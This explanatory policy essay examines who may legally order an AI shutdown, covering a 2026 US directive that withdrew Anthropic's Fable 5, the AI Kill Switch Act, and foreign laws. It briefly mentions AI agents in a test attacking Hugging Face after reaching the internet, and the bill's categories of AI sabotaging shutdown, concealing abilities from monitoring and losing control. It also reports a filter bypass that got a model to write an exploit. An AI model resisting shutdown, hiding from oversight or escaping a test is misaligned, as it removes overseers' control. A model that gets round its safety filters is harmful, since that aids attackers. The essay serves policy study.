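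The company can also make the rule less disruptive by changing which alerts count as severe. Some changes will spare staff needless alerts, but any change can also turn a required pause into an optional one. Somebody outside the research team should approve these changes, after checking how many past alerts the new definition would have downgraded and whether any of those were real.

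## Setting the law on who may order an AI shutdown

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two newest models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

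### The June 2026 directive

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on 9 June with strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks, and had given Mythos, which had fewer filters, only to a small group of organisations that defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's filters. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

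The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest version of the government's case, which comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the order was a last resort against something that could help build a working cyber weapon. Anthropic disputes this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the bypass revealed minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases of the most capable models.

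Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it matters for *L*, the harm that a stop can still prevent, because withdrawing Fable prevents very little if attackers can get the same help from models that stay online. Officials may have feared that the technique would unlock more than the report showed. Nobody could rule that out on the first evening, which is an argument for a brief stop while somebody checks.

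On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. Those rules fit the transfer of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a foreigner. They fit remote use less well, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. Using export law also meant that the order treated people differently by nationality, although the bypass would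 have worked just as well for an American.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that would create a dedicated power to stop AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives the June directive and the Hugging Face incident as the reasons for the bill.

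The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's text of 13 July, covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than 100 million dollars. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous calendar year. A model that its developer uses only internally therefore seems to be exempt. A new model such as Fable might also be exempt, because it would have had no revenue in 2025 if regulators counted each model separately. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could use those updates to close both gaps.

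A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider also requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving its work to an older version.

The Secretary could order any proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

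- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least 100 million dollars of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

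This list fits the two incidents behind the bill poorly. In June a person got around a filter, which is misuse of a model and probably fits none of the four categories. The definition also excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when they reached the internet, but an emergency power should not depend on winning that argument. The loss-of-control category, however, requires no harm, so a cautious Secretary could apply it to fairly minor misbehaviour.

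The order also can't be issued until an incident has happened, as Perez points out, even if harm is imminent. It may be delayed further because a company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California already requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will do so from January 2027. The federal bill could copy the 24-hour deadline.

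The Secretary alone decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither can block an order, so this is not a k-of-n rule. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, which the department must verify. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

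Defying an order could cost up to 20 million dollars a day, and other violations up to 2 million. For a company with 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, the higher penalty would take about two weeks' revenue for each day of defiance. For a company with 50 billion, it would take about 15% of a day's revenue, and paying it might cost less than obeying.

The bill has several protections against political use, including the list of incidents, the proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and the appeal to a court. But it sets no deadline for the report and no penalty for officials who misuse the power. Information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. The bill also sets out no procedure for companies to check that an order is genuine.

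The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but it doesn't tell the Secretary to weigh the harm that the stop itself would do. It lists the risk to critical infrastructure only among the things to consider when writing the rules on capabilities. In the terms used earlier, the proportionality test includes *L* but not *S*.

The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers in its lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress does not, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

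Other bills would let the government act earlier. Six members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December, a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act in the Senate and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Blocking a model before release does less damage than withdrawing it later, because nobody depends on it yet, but blocking it then can't address dangers that appear only in use.

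### Laws in Europe, Korea, Vietnam and California

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven have binding requirements about stopping AI. Three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a running system. The table compares them with S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

| Law | Who can stop the system | When | Main gap |
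|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system; the company using it must suspend its own use | The company has reason to think that normal use poses a risk | No public authority can order anyone to press the stop button |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission, by requiring withdrawal from the market | The Commission finds it necessary | Withdrawal covers the model's availability, not what an agent has already set in motion |
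| Korea, emergency shutdown | The head of any central government agency | A stop is necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers; state agencies can also require it | A serious incident | No set order for the steps of a shutdown |
| California, S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions that the developer wrote down beforehand | No official could order a running system to stop |

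The EU's AI Act requires a stop button that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but it does not define that state. A hospital that suspects a fault must stop using the system and inform its supplier and the authorities, but other hospitals can keep using it, and nobody has to confirm that it has stopped anywhere. The hospital also depends on the supplier for most of what it knows about the system. A national authority can require a correction, but it may give the supplier up to 15 working days, or about three weeks, which is longer than Fable was offline.

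The Commission's power over general-purpose models is stronger. Under the Act, it can "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Korea has the best trigger of the group, because it covers harm that has not happened yet and does not rely on the company's own judgement. A company must comply with a request unless it has good cause not to, but one that ignored the recommendation to build a shutdown function may have nothing to activate. Any of dozens of agency heads can make the request, so somebody is likely to act, but two agencies are also likely to give conflicting instructions. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

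Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, gives both companies and officials a role, and an agency can act without waiting for the company to fail. Officials can also order the suspension of systems that were already running when the law took effect if they pose a risk of serious harm, even before an incident occurs. It would make sense to extend that power to newer systems.

S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to halt a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances. A developer carrying out a shutdown would also have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, so the bill made *S* part of the decision, while the AI Kill Switch Act leaves it out. If a water company uses a model to control its pumps, a good order would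 give the company time to switch to manual control, or let the model keep running for the pumps alone.

### Licences built into chips

All these laws depend on the company obeying them, but the chip licences proposed by the Center for a New American Security would not. A security module on each chip would check for a licence key that somebody has to renew periodically, and the chip would stop working when the licence ran out. Perez notes that this reverses the usual default, since the system stops unless somebody lets it continue.

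Controls built into chips are not ready to use. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) put them in the lowest category of readiness, for ideas that lack even working prototypes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, so they had no reason to understate what chips can do. They rated data-centre controls as ready to use, which makes those a better choice for a law that has to work soon.

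Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes kill switches on principle. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not have them and should not, because a built-in control gives hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that let the government read messages and had security flaws. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, because Chinese regulators had questioned it about suspected back doors a few days earlier. Supporters of on-chip controls reply that a licence can be public and well documented, without secret monitoring or an insecure back door, which addresses the worry about spying but not the one about a single point of attack.

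How serious that worry is depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose chips renew a 30-day licence every day. An attacker would have to keep the licensing service offline for about 29 days before any chip stopped, but a government that refused to renew would have to wait just as long. If the licence lasts an hour and chips renew it every minute, both a refusal and an attack take effect within the hour. The delay that protects against sabotage also makes a long licence useless in a sudden emergency, though it could still enforce a lasting ban on an owner who defies the law. A thief who stole the signing key could keep chips running that the government wanted to stop.

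Coercion is harder to prevent by design. Whoever issues the licences can threaten to withhold them from another country's hospitals and banks, and the June directive showed how quickly a government can cut off foreigners. A k-of-n rule would require several governments to agree before a licence lapsed. This would reduce the threat, but it would also let one government friendly to a dangerous project protect it.

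Critics make a similar objection to the AI Kill Switch Act. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The danger is smaller than with chips, because the bill lets the company that runs each model control its switch. An attacker would have to break into that company or send it a convincing forged order. Requiring confirmation of every order through a second, independent channel would make forgery much harder and add only minutes.

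### The Gulf drilling moratorium

Companies that think a stop order is unjustified can ask a court to block it, as one did successfully in 2010. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that April, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck, a company that served the rigs, sued, and a federal judge blocked the ban on 22 June, 25 days after it began. According to Perez, the judge called the ban a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and criticised the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded.

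The victory changed little, because the department withdrew the ban and in July issued a second one to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the injunction covered only the first ban. By the time the government lifted the second ban in October, rigs had left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. According to one legal study that Perez cites, roughly 60,000 jobs were lost and deepwater permits fell by about 71%. The ban can't account for all of that, since the oil spill and the stricter safety rules that followed also slowed drilling.

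Court review established in less than a month that the government needs evidence about what it stops. But it did not stop officials from reissuing an order, and it could not bring back rigs that had already left. It would also have been too slow for Anthropic, because a court that took 25 days to block the June directive would have ruled on 7 July, a week after the government lifted it.

The judge's objection to treating all rigs alike only partly applies to AI. Rigs differ in equipment and crew, so a fault on one is weak evidence about another. Copies of the same AI model share their faults, just as every Boeing 737 MAX had the same flight-control software, so stopping all copies of a model can be reasonable. Banning every company's advanced models because one had misbehaved would be closer to the drilling ban, and would need evidence that the others shared the fault.

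### Testing limits on a stop order

Perez proposes that an emergency order should include reasons, identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, and expire soon unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The order should also set conditions for restarting and specify who can certify that the company has met them. Those affected should get a prompt review. The June and Gulf cases are a reasonable test of these ideas.

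Written reasons would have helped in June, when Anthropic had to work out which bypass the government meant and the two sides argued in public about what the bypass could do. Some evidence may be too sensitive to publish, but officials can show it to a few company staff with security clearance. Written reasons would also help expose political motives. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with Anthropic. Neither proves that the order was political. If the law made officials explain why they had left out comparable models, a court would have a specific explanation to examine.

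A narrow order needs less evidence than a broad one. Suppose a cyberattack would cost 10 billion dollars, withdrawing a model for a week would cost its users 350 million, and blocking only its cybersecurity work would cost them 14 million. By the threshold *S* / (*S* + *L*), the full withdrawal requires a 3.4% chance that the danger is real, and the partial block requires 0.14%. These figures are invented and assume that the partial block works. A narrow order also has to be one the company can carry out. The June directive was formally narrow because it exempted American users, but Anthropic could filter requests by subject but not by nationality. An order to send more cybersecurity requests to a weaker model would have resembled the eventual fix and left most users unaffected.

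A shutdown order that simply expired after a week, like a timed pause on an AI agent, could let the system restart with the fault still there. But an order with no end date lets officials avoid ever proving their case, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date. As a compromise, the law could let the government stop a system for a week on preliminary evidence and require stronger evidence, checked by an independent expert, for each extension. If the government can't supply that evidence, the order would end once the company had tested the system for the specific danger the order described. A new order based on the same evidence should legally count as an extension. Otherwise, officials could avoid the limit as the Interior Department avoided the injunction.

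A quick review needs technical help as well as a deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June at the latest, with silence counting as a refusal. But the answer would have come from the official who gave the order. In June, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so its agreement carries some weight. Anthropic would have found it harder to trust a less favourable finding. A standing panel of outside experts could avoid that problem and still give a court an opinion within days.

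A shutdown order should state the conditions for restarting from the beginning. Otherwise a government can use the shutdown to bargain for things unrelated to the danger. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The promises Anthropic published that day went well beyond fixing the bypass, and included early government access to future models, dedicated staff for shared government priorities and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic presented them as an extension of earlier cooperation and may have been glad to make them. But a company whose main product is offline will find it hard to refuse, and a less scrupulous government could ask for much more.
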